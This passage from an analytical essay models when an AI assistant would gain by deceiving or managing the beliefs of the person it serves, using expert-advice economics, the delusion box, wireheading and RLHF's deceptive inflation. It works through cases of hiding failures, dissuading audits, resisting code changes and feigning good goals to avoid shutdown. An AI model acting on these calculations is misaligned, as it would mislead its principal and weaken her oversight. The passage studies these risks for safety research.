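It also depends on her knowing the assistant's policy, which she can't see. If she expects truthful reports, an assistant that finds the fund empty can raise her judged utility from 0 to 10 with one lie. If she expects diligence and ignores the reports, her judged utility is 7 whether the assistant works or not, so an assistant with even a slight preference for less effort will neglect the fund. A principal who thinks this through will expect neglect and have a credence of 0.2 that the fund isn't empty. The assistant then doesn't deceive her, but the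 judged and real outcomes are both worth only 2. An assistant that could commit itself to honest work would have produced 7.

### Feelings that depend on beliefs

Felt satisfaction need not rise in proportion to credence. For one principal, most of the comfort may come from having some hope, so going from 0 to 50 percent matters more than going from 50 to 100. Suppose her feeling is 10 times the square root of her credence that the fund is sound. If a diligent assistant tells her nothing, her credence stays at 0.7 and her feeling is 10 × √0.7, or about 8.37. If it always tells her the truth, she feels 10 in seven years out of ten and 0 in the other three, which averages 7. Silence is better for her by 1.37, even though she is rational and knows why the assistant is silent.

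Another principal may hate uncertainty and feel good only when she is nearly sure. If her feeling is 10 times her credence squared, silence yields 10 × 0.7² = 4.9 and disclosure still yields 7, so the assistant should tell her everything.

| Target | Truth, fully believed | Constant good news, credence 0.9 | Silence, credence 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged outcome, 10 × credence | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Feeling, 10 × √credence | 7 | 9.49 | 8.37 |
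| Feeling, 10 × credence² | 7 | 8.1 | 4.9 |

Lying beats telling the truth on all three targets when the principal is credulous enough. The credence required is above 0.49 for the square-root principal and above about 0.84 for the squared one.

Kőszegi (2003), in *Health anxiety and patient behavior*, gives the rule behind these numbers. Information leaves the average belief unchanged and only spreads beliefs out. By Jensen's inequality, this lowers average feeling if the curve from belief to feeling is concave (it flattens as it rises) and raises average feeling if the curve is convex (it steepens as it rises). Kőszegi calls people with concave curves *information-averse* and people with convex ones *information-loving*. Someone whose curve is a straight line is *information-neutral*, as is an assistant that aims at the judged outcome.

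The case for silence is weaker when the principal can use the information. Suppose that a principal who learns of a failure in time can rescue money worth 3. Her expected value is then 3 out of 10, and the square-root principal feels 10 × √0.3, or 5.48, on hearing the bad news. Disclosure now averages 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5.48 = 8.64, slightly more than silence. If she could rescue only 2, silence would still have the higher average.

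### Patients who would rather not know

Economists usually assume that information matters only because it improves decisions. Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, extended expected utility theory to people who feel hope or anxiety before an uncertainty is resolved, by treating a person's beliefs as part of the outcome. Their theory does not include an expert. Its main result is that such feelings can make people's choices inconsistent over time. Someone may plan one thing while the outcome is far off and prefer another once the anticipation has passed. Caplin and Leahy mainly applied the theory to asset prices, but economists soon used it to study medical consultations.

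In Kőszegi's 2003 model, a patient can learn her diagnosis for free and use it to choose a treatment. She weighs the fear of bad news against the benefit of correct treatment. Real patients seem to make this trade-off. Kőszegi cites studies by Caryn Lerman and colleagues in which 40 percent of high-risk patients declined a test for genetic susceptibility to breast and ovarian cancer, and 57 percent of people at high risk of a type of colon cancer declined to learn their results. The results were free and anonymous, so cost and privacy don't explain the refusals well.

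Kőszegi shows that an anxious patient will almost never avoid minor news but may avoid very bad news. This is surprising, because one might expect a serious illness to make patients overcome their fear. Minor news changes her beliefs only a little, and over such a small range the curve relating her beliefs to her feelings is nearly straight. The emotional effects of possible good and bad news therefore roughly cancel out, and she chooses based on the benefit of proper treatment. If every possible diagnosis is fully curable, she always wants to know.

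A patient who stays away from the doctor chooses not to know, but a doctor or an assistant who already has the information has to decide for her whether she learns it.

### Why a benevolent expert loses credibility

In Caplin and Leahy (2004), *The supply of information by a concerned expert*, a patient faces an operation that may be low-risk or high-risk. The doctor knows which, can prove it, and wants only what is best for the patient. Barigozzi and Levaggi (2005), in *New Developments in Physician Agency*, a survey of this literature, set out the formulas. If *p* is the patient's credence that the operation is low-risk, an information-averse patient's feeling before the operation is

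*a* × *p* − *b* × (*p* − 1/2)².

The first term means that the patient welcomes good news, and the second means that the patient dislikes moving away from even odds in either direction. For a patient who likes information, the minus sign becomes a plus.

The doctor would like to tell the second patient everything and the first, who is information-averse, nothing. Suppose *a* = *b* = 1. With no information, the first patient thinks the operation is equally likely to be low-risk or high-risk, and his feeling is 0.5. Learning that it is low-risk raises his feeling to 0.75, and learning that it is high-risk lowers it to −0.25, so full disclosure averages 0.25 and silence is better. But when the doctor has good news, she can raise his feeling from 0.5 to 0.75 by sharing it, and because she is kind, she does. The patient knows this, so when she says nothing, he infers that the operation is high-risk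 and feels as bad as if she had told him. The doctor ends up revealing everything to both patients, though she and the first patient would both have preferred a rule of silence for him.

The same thing happens to an assistant that can prove the fund is sound. Its square-root principal would stay at 8.37 if the assistant always kept quiet. But in good years it can raise her to 10 by sending the records. Once she expects that, she takes silence to mean the fund has failed, and her average falls back to 7.

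Caplin and Leahy also argue that the doctor can't work out what to do from data on people's choices, which economists usually use to derive utility functions. One difficulty is that she calculates the patient's feelings from what he believes and his prospects from what she knows, so she has to put a value on his feeling safe when he isn't. No patient can knowingly choose that combination, so his choices don't show how much he would value it.

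Experts often can't prove what they know, because much of it is a matter of judgment. In *Emotional Agency* (2006), Kőszegi models an expert who sees how good the client's situation is but can't prove it. The client's utility is a weighted sum of how things turn out and how well he expects them to turn out, and the expert maximizes the same sum. The client chooses between two actions, one suited to good situations and the other to bad ones. For example, a cancer patient might choose between aggressive treatment, which makes sense if there is reasonable hope, and palliative care, which is better if there isn't.

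Kőszegi first shows that such an expert can communicate almost nothing except a recommendation. If there were a gloomy and a cheerful way of recommending aggressive treatment, she would always pick the cheerful one, and the patient would learn to ignore the difference. But the recommendation still affects what the patient believes about his condition, so she biases it toward the more hopeful option. When a patient falls just short of the point where aggressive treatment is worthwhile, recommending it does him little physical harm and makes him much more hopeful.

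Suppose the best health a patient can reach is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and that aggressive treatment is the right choice above 5 and palliative care below. The wrong choice lowers health by one point for each point of distance from 5, and feelings and health count equally. If a doctor always recommended the right treatment, patients would expect a health of 7.5 after a recommendation of aggressive treatment and 2.5 after one of palliative care, for an average of 5. In Kőszegi's equilibrium, where patients understand the doctor's motives and she responds to how they interpret her, she recommends aggressive treatment to everyone above 0.92, which is about 91 percent of patients instead of 50 percent. Patients who hear this more hopeful recommendation now expect only 4.54, the others expect 0.46, and average health and average expectation are both 4.17.

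So the doctor's kindness makes her patients worse off by every measure, including how they feel. Kőszegi calls strong feelings self-defeating, since the more weight a client puts on them, the worse the advice he gets. The distortion shrinks when mistakes do more harm. If the wrong choice does three times as much harm in the same example, the cutoff rises to 3.5 and the average to about 4.66.

The problem can be worse when the expert acts for the client instead of advising him. A client can ignore worthless advice, but he can't stop an agent from choosing the action that suggests good news. Kőszegi describes an army whose commanders defend a hopeless city because the soldiers would learn from a withdrawal how badly the war is going. The soldiers see through this and lose heart anyway, and the commanders might have done better to commit in advance to surrendering the city whatever the circumstances.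 With the fund, an assistant that protects the principal's mood may similarly put off selling other investments to rebuild the reserve, because the sale would alert her to the loss.

In *Information Greenhouse*, Chen (2024) also concludes from these models that an expert's good intentions destroy her credibility even when her interests and the client's are identical. Each time the expert decides what to say, she takes the client's beliefs as given and considers only how to make that moment better. But those beliefs depend on everything she would have said in other circumstances. A single comforting exaggeration seems harmless to her, but the habit gives the client less reason to believe any of her good news.

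Managing the beliefs of credulous people raises their utility at the expense of their health. If the patients in the example took every recommendation at face value, the doctor would recommend aggressive treatment to all of them. They would expect a health of 7.5 and get 3.75. Since feelings count for half, their average utility would be 5.63, higher than the 5 they would get from honest advice.

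Doctors do seem to err toward optimism. *Bias and asymmetric loss in expert forecasts* found that physicians overpredicted their patients' survival at each of three steps: estimating the range of possibilities, picking a single figure from that range, and deciding what to tell the patient. Only the last step could be an attempt to manage the patient's beliefs. The first two show optimism in the doctors' own estimates, which the models of kind experts don't explain.

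### Experts who can commit

An expert who could commit to a policy before learning the facts would avoid much of this problem. In Kőszegi's model, a doctor who committed to recommending the right treatment would maximize both health and average feelings. If no one can write a rule that detailed, the next best option can be to commit to ignoring the information. Kőszegi interprets the United States' terrorism alerts after September 2001 as an example. In his view, officials would be reluctant to issue a warning that really frightened people, so they kept the threat level high nearly all the time and said that they would.

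Schweizer and Szech (2016), in *Optimal Revelation of Life-Changing Information*, ask what medical test a patient would want if a doctor could design any test. Their main example is Huntington's disease, an incurable genetic disorder that appears around age 40. A child with one affected parent has a 50 percent risk, and an almost perfect test exists, but many people at risk put off taking it for years. Knowing would help them plan a career and a family, but it could also take away all hope.

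The best test often has just two results, a precise good one that means the patient doesn't have the mutation and a vague bad one. Schweizer and Szech illustrate this with someone who has an even chance of surviving a certain number of years. If she will survive, the test reveals this 30 percent of the time, and in every other case she gets the vague result. That result lowers her estimated chance from 50 percent to 0.35/0.85, or about 41 percent. She may therefore learn that she will survive, but she can't learn that she won't. They derive this design for patients whose aversion to information is stronger when the news is bad, and who mainly need precise information to plan well. It also suits patients who overreact to the difference between near-certainty and certainty.

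A laboratory could run such a test on a mixture of blood from two people at risk. If the mutation is absent, neither person has it. If it is present, and each person started with a 50 percent risk, each risk rises to two thirds. The doctor never learns more than the patient does, so she has nothing to hide or hint at. The patient agrees to the test knowing how it works, and both possible results are truthful.

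Lipnowski and Mathevet generalize this to any client whose well-being depends on beliefs. Their expert also commits to a policy before learning the facts and wants only the client's good. They distinguish people who dislike information itself from people who dislike it even after taking into account how they could use it. Someone about to give a talk may not want to hear about embarrassing typos in his slides if his laptop is at home, but he would want to know if he had it with him and could fix them.

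An expert should tell everything to people who like information for its own sake, and nothing to people who prefer to go without it even when they can use it. People in the speaker's position are harder to advise because they dislike information but can use it. Lipnowski and Mathevet prove that the expert need only recommend an action to them, without explaining the evidence. A client who hates changing his mind should hear either the whole truth or nothing. The published version, Lipnowski and Mathevet (2018), adds that a person struggling with temptation should not know what he is missing.

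Lipnowski and Mathevet's most striking example is a patient who welcomes good news but has no adequate response to a high risk of illness. Telling him only good news fails because he would infer bad news from silence. The best policy is sometimes to recommend unnecessary drastic measures, such as giving up smoking forever, to some healthy patients, so that sick patients who get the same advice can keep some hope. With the parameter values used for the paper's graph and an even chance of illness, about 18 percent of healthy patients would get this recommendation. Anyone who got it would know he had a 15 percent chance of being healthy.

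| Model | The expert's position | What the client learns |
|---|---|---|
| Caplin and Leahy, 2004 | Has proof, can't commit | Everything |
| Kőszegi, 2006 | Has no proof, can't commit | A recommendation tilted toward good news |
| Schweizer and Szech | Commits to a test | Precise good news or vague bad news |
| Lipnowski and Mathevet | Commits to a policy | Everything, nothing or something in between, depending on the client |

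The expert comes closest to lying in Kőszegi's model, where she recommends treatments she knows to be wrong. With commitment, she coarsens or withholds information under a rule the client knows. Designers could give an AI this kind of commitment by fixing how it reports before it learns anything about the fund, provided the principal can verify that they did. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), a sender who runs experiments in private and may hide results can do without commitment if it has to show how it designed any experiment whose result it reveals.

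Chen's model drops the assumption of identical interests. The doctor wants the patient to be healthy, and the patient avoids tests because he fears the results. If even a very pessimistic patient would agree to the test, the doctor does best to warn him beforehand how dangerous the untreated disease is. Otherwise, she promises to comfort him if the result is bad. The promise gets him tested, but once comforted he may become too optimistic and skip the treatment.

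Most of these models also assume that the expert knows what the client's feelings are like. In *The supply of information in an emotional setting*, Glycopantis and Stavropoulou (2011) model a doctor who has to guess whether a patient wants details, and find that the patient completely disregards the doctor's recommendation when the guess is wrong. An assistant that decides its principal is the square-root type and withholds information for her sake also risks having its advice ignored.

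### When deception pays

Deception benefits the assistant only if it controls what the principal sees. If the bank mails her its own statement, her credence follows the statement, and judged utility falls back to 7 for diligence and 2 for neglect. But partial control can be enough. Suppose she knows that a diligent assistant has records to show only 80 percent of the time, and it sends them only when they are good. She receives no records in 44 percent of years, either because the assistant has none or because it is hiding a failure, and her credence in those years is 0.14/0.44, or about 0.32. A hidden failure therefore scores 3.2 instead of 0. Kőszegi finds that kind experts with provable information also share good news and hide bad news whenever they might plausibly have no information, except that they may disclose very bad news if the client needs it to avoid a serious mistake.

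The principal also has to be credulous in some way, such as overrating good news, starting with too high an opinion of the assistant, or failing to notice what is missing. If she has none of these weaknesses, deceiving her doesn't raise her average judged utility, though silence may still make her feel better. Similarly, errors in raters' beliefs are what let AI models trained on human ratings gain by deceiving them. An assistant that serves real outcomes, by contrast, could gain from a lie that changed what she did.

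Lying can beat honest work only if real success is uncertain or takes effort. If honest work succeeds with probability *q* and takes effort that lowers the assistant's score by *e*, it scores 10*q* − *e*, while neglect with false reports scores 10*c*. Lying therefore wins when the principal's credence *c* is greater than *q* − *e*/10. With *q* at 0.7 and *e* at 1, that means any credence above 0.6. The temptation should therefore be greatest on the hardest tasks, which are often the ones a principal can least judge for herself.

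Finally, the principal must learn the truth only after she judges the outcome, or never. Suppose the principal whose credence is 0.9 has probability *d* of learning the fund's true state before she judges. Neglect with false reports then scores 9 − 7*d*, which beats honest diligence only if *d* is below 2/7, or about 29 percent. Diligence with false reports scores 9 − 2*d*, so any chance of discovery gives the assistant a reason to work. But even certain discovery only lowers that score to 7, the same as for honest diligence, so the assistant gains nothing by being honest unless she also punishes the lie.

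Lost trust is one such punishment. Over ten years, an honest, diligent assistant earns 70. One that lies earns 9 a year until the principal finds out, and perhaps 2 a year afterwards if she then assumes the worst. Lying earns 76 in total if she takes eight years to find out, but only 69 if she takes seven. Lost trust does not deter an assistant that expects her to replace it before she finds out, or that is scored only on this year's report, because it has no later earnings to lose.

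## The delusion box: agents that can choose what is observed

An assistant that writes its principal's reports controls only part of what she sees. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied a more extreme case, an agent that can control all of its own observations. They gave it a *delusion box*, which lets the agent replace the observations from its environment with ones it chooses. Their agents have no principal and fool only themselves, but much of the reasoning also applies to an AI that aims at someone else's experience.

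### How the box works

At each step, the agent acts and then receives an observation. Its *interaction history*, *h*, is everything it has done and observed so far, and its utility is a function of *h*. An interaction history contains much less than a world history, because it leaves out whatever the agent didn't observe.

The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with a probability for every environment that a computer program could generate and drops the ones that don't fit what it observes. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility over future steps, with a *horizon function* setting how much each step counts. Ring and Orseau took this design from AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run. They wanted an agent guaranteed to find the best strategy, so that if it uses the box, poor reasoning can't be the reason.

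The box sits between the environment and the agent. When the environment sends an observation *o*ₑ, the agent receives

*o* = *d*(*o*ₑ),

where *d* is a function from observations to observations. The agent writes the program for *d* as part of its action, so every action consists of instructions for the box and an ordinary action in the world beyond it. At first, *d* passes everything through unchanged. The agent doesn't know at the start that it has a box, and has to discover this by trying things out.

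### The reward-seeking agent

Each observation the *reward-seeking agent* receives includes a reward between 0 and 1. Its utility at each step is the reward it has just received, and it adds these up over a fixed number of future steps. It can program the box to show a reward of 1 every time.

Whether it does so depends on how sure it is that the box exists. Call this probability *P*, and let *r* be the reward the agent expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Using the box yields 1 if it exists and, at worst, nothing if it doesn't, so the expected reward is at least *P*. Leaving the box alone yields *r* if it exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, so the expected reward is at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*). The agent will therefore use the box once

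*P* > *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*), which is the same as *P* > 1/(2 − *r*).

An agent that expects 0.5 from honest work will use the box once it is more than 67 percent sure the box exists. An agent that expects 0.9 has more to lose, so it needs to be 91 percent sure.

These thresholds are somewhat high because the derivation assumes that honest work would earn the maximum reward in a world without a box. If it would earn *r* there too, *P* only has to exceed *r*, which is 50 percent in the first case and 90 percent in the second. If trying to program a nonexistent box loses no reward, any chance that the box exists is enough.

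The threshold 1/(2 − *r*) is below 1 whenever *r* is below 1, so only an agent that already expects perfect rewards has no reason to use the box. If the world contains a box, any other agent can eventually raise *P* above the threshold by exploring. Ring and Orseau assume that this exploration has already happened.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) proves a similar result from stronger assumptions. It assumes that an action available in every state always produces the maximum observed reward of 1, and that the average reward from ordinary work never exceeds some limit below 1. If rewards lose a tenth of their value with each step of delay, an agent that always manipulates its observations gets 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10, while one that always works for 0.5 a step gets 5. The proof is short because the assumptions already imply most of the conclusion.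 Real systems may not have a form of manipulation that is always available and never fails.

### Three other agents

The *goal-seeking agent* gets a utility of 1 when it reaches its goal and 0 otherwise, and each step of delay halves the value of success. This design is weak because the agent recognizes success only from its observations. A goal might take ten steps of real work, while three observations could look the same as success. Using the box is then worth at least *P* × 2⁻³ to the agent, compared with at most 2⁻¹⁰ for doing the work, so it will use the box if *P* is above 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8 percent. If faking success took as long as achieving it, this argument would give the agent no reason to use the box.

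The *prediction-seeking agent* gets 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the probability it had spread over possible environments, so the less likely it first thought the truth was, the more mistakes it may make before settling on it. If it gave its exact environment a one in a million chance, it may make about 20 mistakes before identifying it. If it gave a one in eight chance to there being a box of some kind, about three mistakes will convince it that there is one. It can then have the box produce an endless row of zeros and never make another mistake.

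The *knowledge-seeking agent* has the opposite goal. Its utility is −*ρ*(*h*), counted only at a fixed distance in the future, where *ρ*(*h*) is the total prior probability of all the environments that still fit its history. It does best by ruling out as many environments as it can, so it looks for observations it can't predict. Observations it writes for itself don't help it distinguish between the environments that contain a box. Ring and Orseau conclude that it won't use the box consistently, which doesn't rule out occasional use.

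| Agent | Its utility | What it has the box show | Uses the box constantly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward | A reward of 1, with other information unchanged | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | 1 on observing success | The shortest sequence that counts as success | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 for each correct prediction | Something easy to predict | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | −*ρ*(*h*) | Nothing that teaches it about the world | No |

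Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments" instead of theorems with proofs. *Model-based Utility Functions* also says that the arguments, though written formally, fall short of complete proofs. The argument about knowledge is one of the looser ones. It concerns an ideal agent that fully knows its true environment, and Ring and Orseau merely expect an agent that is still learning to behave similarly. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* adds the condition that the box can't generate truly random observations, because those would give the agent as much unpredictability as it wanted.

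Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI. That seems a strange recommendation for anyone who wants work done. A knowledge-seeking manager of the reserve fund would not care whether the fund stayed sound, and might prefer a risky investment to a safe one because it would learn more from the result. It would also have reason to lie to the principal if lying let it run more experiments.

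### What the agent knows

"Delusion" is a slightly misleading name for what these agents do, because an agent's history includes its own actions and so records that it programmed the box. The reward-seeking agent replaces only its reward and still receives its other observations, so it isn't mistaken about anything. Ring and Orseau compare it to a drug user who can still reason and take in information. The other two agents that use the box lose their information about the world, because they have to replace the observations that would have provided it.

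Bill Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, considers the reward-seeking agent exactly analogous to the rats that pressed a bar to send current into their own reward centres in James Olds and Peter Milner's 1954 experiment. Agents without a reward signal have nothing that corresponds to the current, so for them he treats the delusion box as a natural extension of wireheading.

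It is less clear how far the model applies to systems trained with rewards. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that reinforcement learning works badly for generally intelligent agents because they have an incentive to take over the reward sensor. This follows for an agent that plans to maximize its future reward, but a system rewarded for looking after a fund could come to care about the fund instead. The delusion box shows what an agent with a particular goal would do, but leaves open whether training produces that goal.

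### Putting the principal in the box

The box can also sit between the world and the principal. The AI then receives its own observations unaltered, but the principal sees *d*(*o*ₑ), and the AI chooses *d*. If the AI's utility is how satisfied she feels, it will choose whatever *d* makes her feel most satisfied.

One proposed way to prevent self-delusion is a *model-based utility function*, which an agent computes from its model of the world instead of from its raw observations. An agent that cares about the fund in this way gains nothing by faking its own view of the balance. But the principal's mind is also part of the world. If an AI's utility depends on her satisfaction, it can use a perfectly accurate model to predict, correctly, that she will feel better inside the box. A better model even helps the AI maintain the illusion, because it has to know what is really happening to anticipate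 what might expose it.

Defining utility over possible worlds doesn't help either if the function counts only the experiences in those worlds. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2014) imagines a programmer who wants a utility function that ranks possible worlds by how much happiness they contain. He argues that this function would be very hard to write, because "happiness" has to be defined in terms of operations a computer can carry out. Even if the programmer managed it, a world full of happy people in delusion boxes would still score highly.

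Researchers had noticed the danger before anyone described a delusion box. In 2001, Hibbard proposed that AI should learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and use that happiness to reinforce its own behavior. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, he concedes that such an AI might alter people so that they express more happiness. A cartoon in the book shows an AI that earns rewards by helping a man, then operates on his brain, after which it gets the rewards whether or not it helps him. Hibbard credits Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI, with discussing in 2005 how an AI rewarded by humans might manipulate or threaten them.

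A delusion box falsifies the information an agent receives but leaves alone the mechanism that turns that information into a reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls interference with that mechanism *reward function tampering*. In one of its hypothetical examples, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer designs its own update, which makes its reward function always give the maximum. For a human principal, the brain surgery and the euphoric drug correspond to tampering with the mechanism. The false letters about the fund correspond to the delusion box, so belief management works even on people whose judgment is sound.

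*Value learners & wireheading* offers a quick test for designs in which people supply the AI's values. The test is whether the AI would expect to gain by pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains. We can run the same test with a button that puts the principal in a delusion box. An AI that aims at her felt satisfaction or her judged outcome would press it if the illusion were good enough. An AI that aims at the state of the fund would gain nothing from the illusion itself, though it might still press the button to stop her from interfering.

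### Holodecks and forced smiles

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related point about human values in *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007). The futurist Greg Stock had told him that pills would one day simulate the joy of scientific discovery and be so much more fun that real research couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would therefore make sure never to take the pills.

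Nozick's reader chooses whether to enter the experience machine, but Yudkowsky also considers people who don't get to choose. He would be disturbed if people lived in *holodecks* (simulated surroundings, as in *Star Trek*) even if they didn't know it. He calls this an important ethical issue if some agents could secretly move people into holodecks and replace their loved ones with mindless copies. He also worries about agents powerful enough to "helpfully tweak people's futures without their knowledge," because he cares whether people reached a good outcome through their own efforts.

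Yudkowsky still thinks feelings matter. He wouldn't value beautiful pictures on a screensaver in a locked room that nobody ever saw, and he thinks the full value of a scientific discovery requires both a real discovery and a person who takes joy in it. An AI that aimed at this combination couldn't get a full score by putting someone in a box. But he is describing his own values, and he gives someone who would happily take the pill little reason to refuse it. He also doesn't say how often an AI would have a reason to build the holodeck, which depends on what the AI maximizes.

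Bostrom does discuss what the AI maximizes, using the term *perverse instantiation*. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, defines this as an AI doing what you ask, but in an unforeseen and destructive way. The philosopher John Danaher goes through Bostrom's examples in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Programmers who tell an AI to make people smile are thinking of jokes, but paralyzing people's faces into a permanent smile would be more efficient. If the programmers rule out interfering with facial muscles, the AI can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask it to make people happy instead, it can implant electrodes in their pleasure centres.

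Each new instruction gets closer to what the programmers want, but the last one still specifies only a feeling, not what would normally cause it. The electrodes make people happy without deceiving them about anything. Deception would be the perverse solution only if the goal depended on what people believe, as it would if the programmers told the AI to make people confident that their affairs were in order. The AI could then achieve the goal with a delusion box, without any surgery.

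Bostrom grants that an intelligent AI might realize that nobody meant this, but argues that its goal is to make us happy, so it "will care about what we meant only instrumentally." It might even find out what the programmers meant so that it can pretend to care and keep them from shutting it down before it is strong enough to resist.

Danaher has reservations about this answer. He thinks that if an AI could hide its goals in this way, we could claim to know significantly less, because good behavior would no longer be evidence of good goals. He also notes Richard Loosemore's objection that the problem assumes a particular style of AI that developers needn't adopt. The objection has some force today, because language models learn from human writing what people usually mean by "make us happy" and can explain why electrodes wouldn't count. But a system's training can reward something other than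 what an instruction means, so the system may understand the instruction correctly and still aim at something else.

### A principal can open the box

Ring and Orseau's agent programs its own delusion box, so there is no one inside to object. A principal whose AI puts her in a box hasn't agreed to it, and she may care strongly about whether it happens. She also has her own beliefs about how likely she is to be deceived, and she can complain, investigate or take the work away from the assistant.

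The delusion box can replace every observation, but the fund's owner can check what she is told by asking the bank or trying to withdraw money. Deceiving her also takes effort, while using the box in the model takes none. When the real work is easy and a convincing illusion is hard to maintain, an AI that cares only about her satisfaction may do best by doing the work.

But the better the illusion, the less reason she has to investigate. If she wants protection from a very capable AI, she needs to arrange it before she is deceived, or rely on someone outside the delusion box.

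The possibility of discovery also changes what the AI has reason to do. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the code can stay as it is or turn into a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to show a reward of 0. The best reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive, because the box already gives it the maximum reward and it only has to prevent anyone from changing its code. A goal-seeking agent might first look for somewhere safe to use its box, which Ring and Orseau suggest it could do by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

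An assistant whose principal is in the box has a similar reason to protect the arrangement. Suppose the illusion gives her a satisfaction of 10 a year, while honest work averages 7 as before. If she discovers the truth, she withdraws the task, and the assistant scores nothing from that year on. With a 10 percent chance of discovery each year, the illusion is worth about 59 over ten years, less than the 70 from honest work. With a 5 percent chance, it is worth about 76. An assistant that could halve the risk, for example by talking her out of an audit, would then do better by deceiving her. Her power to investigate therefore discourages deception only if the assistant can't weaken it.

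## Training on the judgments of people who see only part of the result

Ring and Orseau wrote their agents' goals by hand and studied how the agents would then behave. Today's language models acquire whatever goals they have in training, much of which rewards outputs that people approve of. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what such training favors when the people giving approval see only part of what the AI did. They found that it favors something close to the judged outcome, and they proved that the resulting behavior can go wrong in two ways.

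### Learning values from comparisons

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a person called the rater looks at two of a model's outputs and picks the better one. The developer uses many of these choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, to give outputs scores that predict which one raters will pick. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, to adjust the original model until its outputs score well. The developer never has to write down what makes an output good. OpenAI used RLHF for ChatGPT, and Google, Meta and Anthropic have used it or close variants for Gemini, Llama and Claude.

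To get from choices to scores, the learner needs an assumption about how raters choose. Write *h* for everything that happens in one attempt at a task, and *G*(*h*) for its *return*, the total value of those events to the rater. The usual assumption is that she prefers *h* to *h*′ with probability

σ(β × (*G*(*h*) − *G*(*h*′))), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

and β measures how consistently she picks the better one. If β is 1, she picks an attempt that is better by 1 about 73 percent of the time, and one that is better by 3 about 95 percent of the time. The learner runs this backwards. When it sees a rater choose one attempt over another 73 percent of the time, it infers a difference of 1. With unlimited comparisons, it can recover the whole of *G* except for an added constant, which makes no difference to which policy is best.

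That result assumes that the rater sees all of *h*. In an early OpenAI experiment, people rated videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes gave good ratings when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle it seemed to be holding the ball. ChatGPT users may see even less. Lang and colleagues point out that users can give the model's answers a thumbs up or down without seeing the online content it read, and that OpenAI's privacy policy lets the company train on this feedback.

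### The return as it looks to the rater

The model of Lang and colleagues adds two things to the standard picture. The rater sees only an observation *O*(*h*), such as a log file, and she has a belief *B*(*h*′ | *o*), her probability that *h*′ is what happened, given that she saw *o*. Her belief can be any probability distribution, sensible or not. An attempt then looks to her as if it were worth

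*G*ₒᵦₛ(*h*) = Σ *B*(*h*′ | *O*(*h*)) × *G*(*h*′),

where the sum runs over everything that might have happened. This is the judged outcome again, with an observation in place of the assistant's report.

Her choices now depend on differences in *G*ₒᵦₛ, but the standard algorithm still treats them as differences in *G*. When it turns a 73 percent preference into a difference of 1, that 1 is a difference in how good the two attempts look. With unlimited data, it learns *G*ₒᵦₛ up to a constant, so the second stage of training searches for the policy with the highest average *G*ₒᵦₛ. The same problem affects *direct preference optimization*, a popular variant that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

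The derivation only identifies which policies score highest, without assuming that the AI intends to deceive anyone. It does assume that observations are *deterministic*, meaning that the same events always produce the same observation. The problem arises because different events can also produce the same observation. If observations were partly random, the learner would see choices averaged over several possible observations, and working backwards from that average would not give exactly *G*ₒᵦₛ.

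### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A policy's true value is its average *G*, and its apparent value is its average *G*ₒᵦₛ. For a single attempt, the *overestimation error* is *G*ₒᵦₛ − *G* if the attempt looks better than it is, and 0 otherwise. The *underestimation error* is *G* − *G*ₒᵦₛ if the attempt looks worse than it is, and 0 otherwise. A policy's two errors are the averages of these over the attempts it produces.

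Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, each relative to some reference policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher overestimation error and a higher apparent value than the reference. They base the first failure on a definition of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, which doesn't require intent. A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower underestimation error and a lower true value than the reference. They give the example of a PhD student who meets with an advisor for an hour a week. The student could describe last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning, but instead describes it in detail for the whole hour. The advisor ends up better informed, but the other 45 minutes would have been better spent on planning.

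Their main theorem, Theorem 4.5, assumes deterministic observations. It compares a policy that is truly optimal but not optimal according to RLHF with one that is optimal according to RLHF but not truly optimal. Relative to the first, the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof starts from the fact that, for any attempt, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals *G*ₒᵦₛ − *G*, since at most one of the errors is above zero. Averaged over attempts, this difference equals the policy's apparent value minus its true value. The policy that RLHF prefers looks better than the optimal policy but is worse, so its apparent value exceeds its true value by more than the optimal policy's does. It must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation or both. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li,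 Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality. A worse policy can look optimal only if it gains at least as much from the evaluator's errors as it loses in true return.

So the theorem mostly follows from its definitions, and it doesn't establish how often RLHF prefers the wrong policy or how much harm this does. It doesn't apply if the policy that looks best is the best. The examples do more to show when the policy that looks best isn't.

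### Hiding a failed installation

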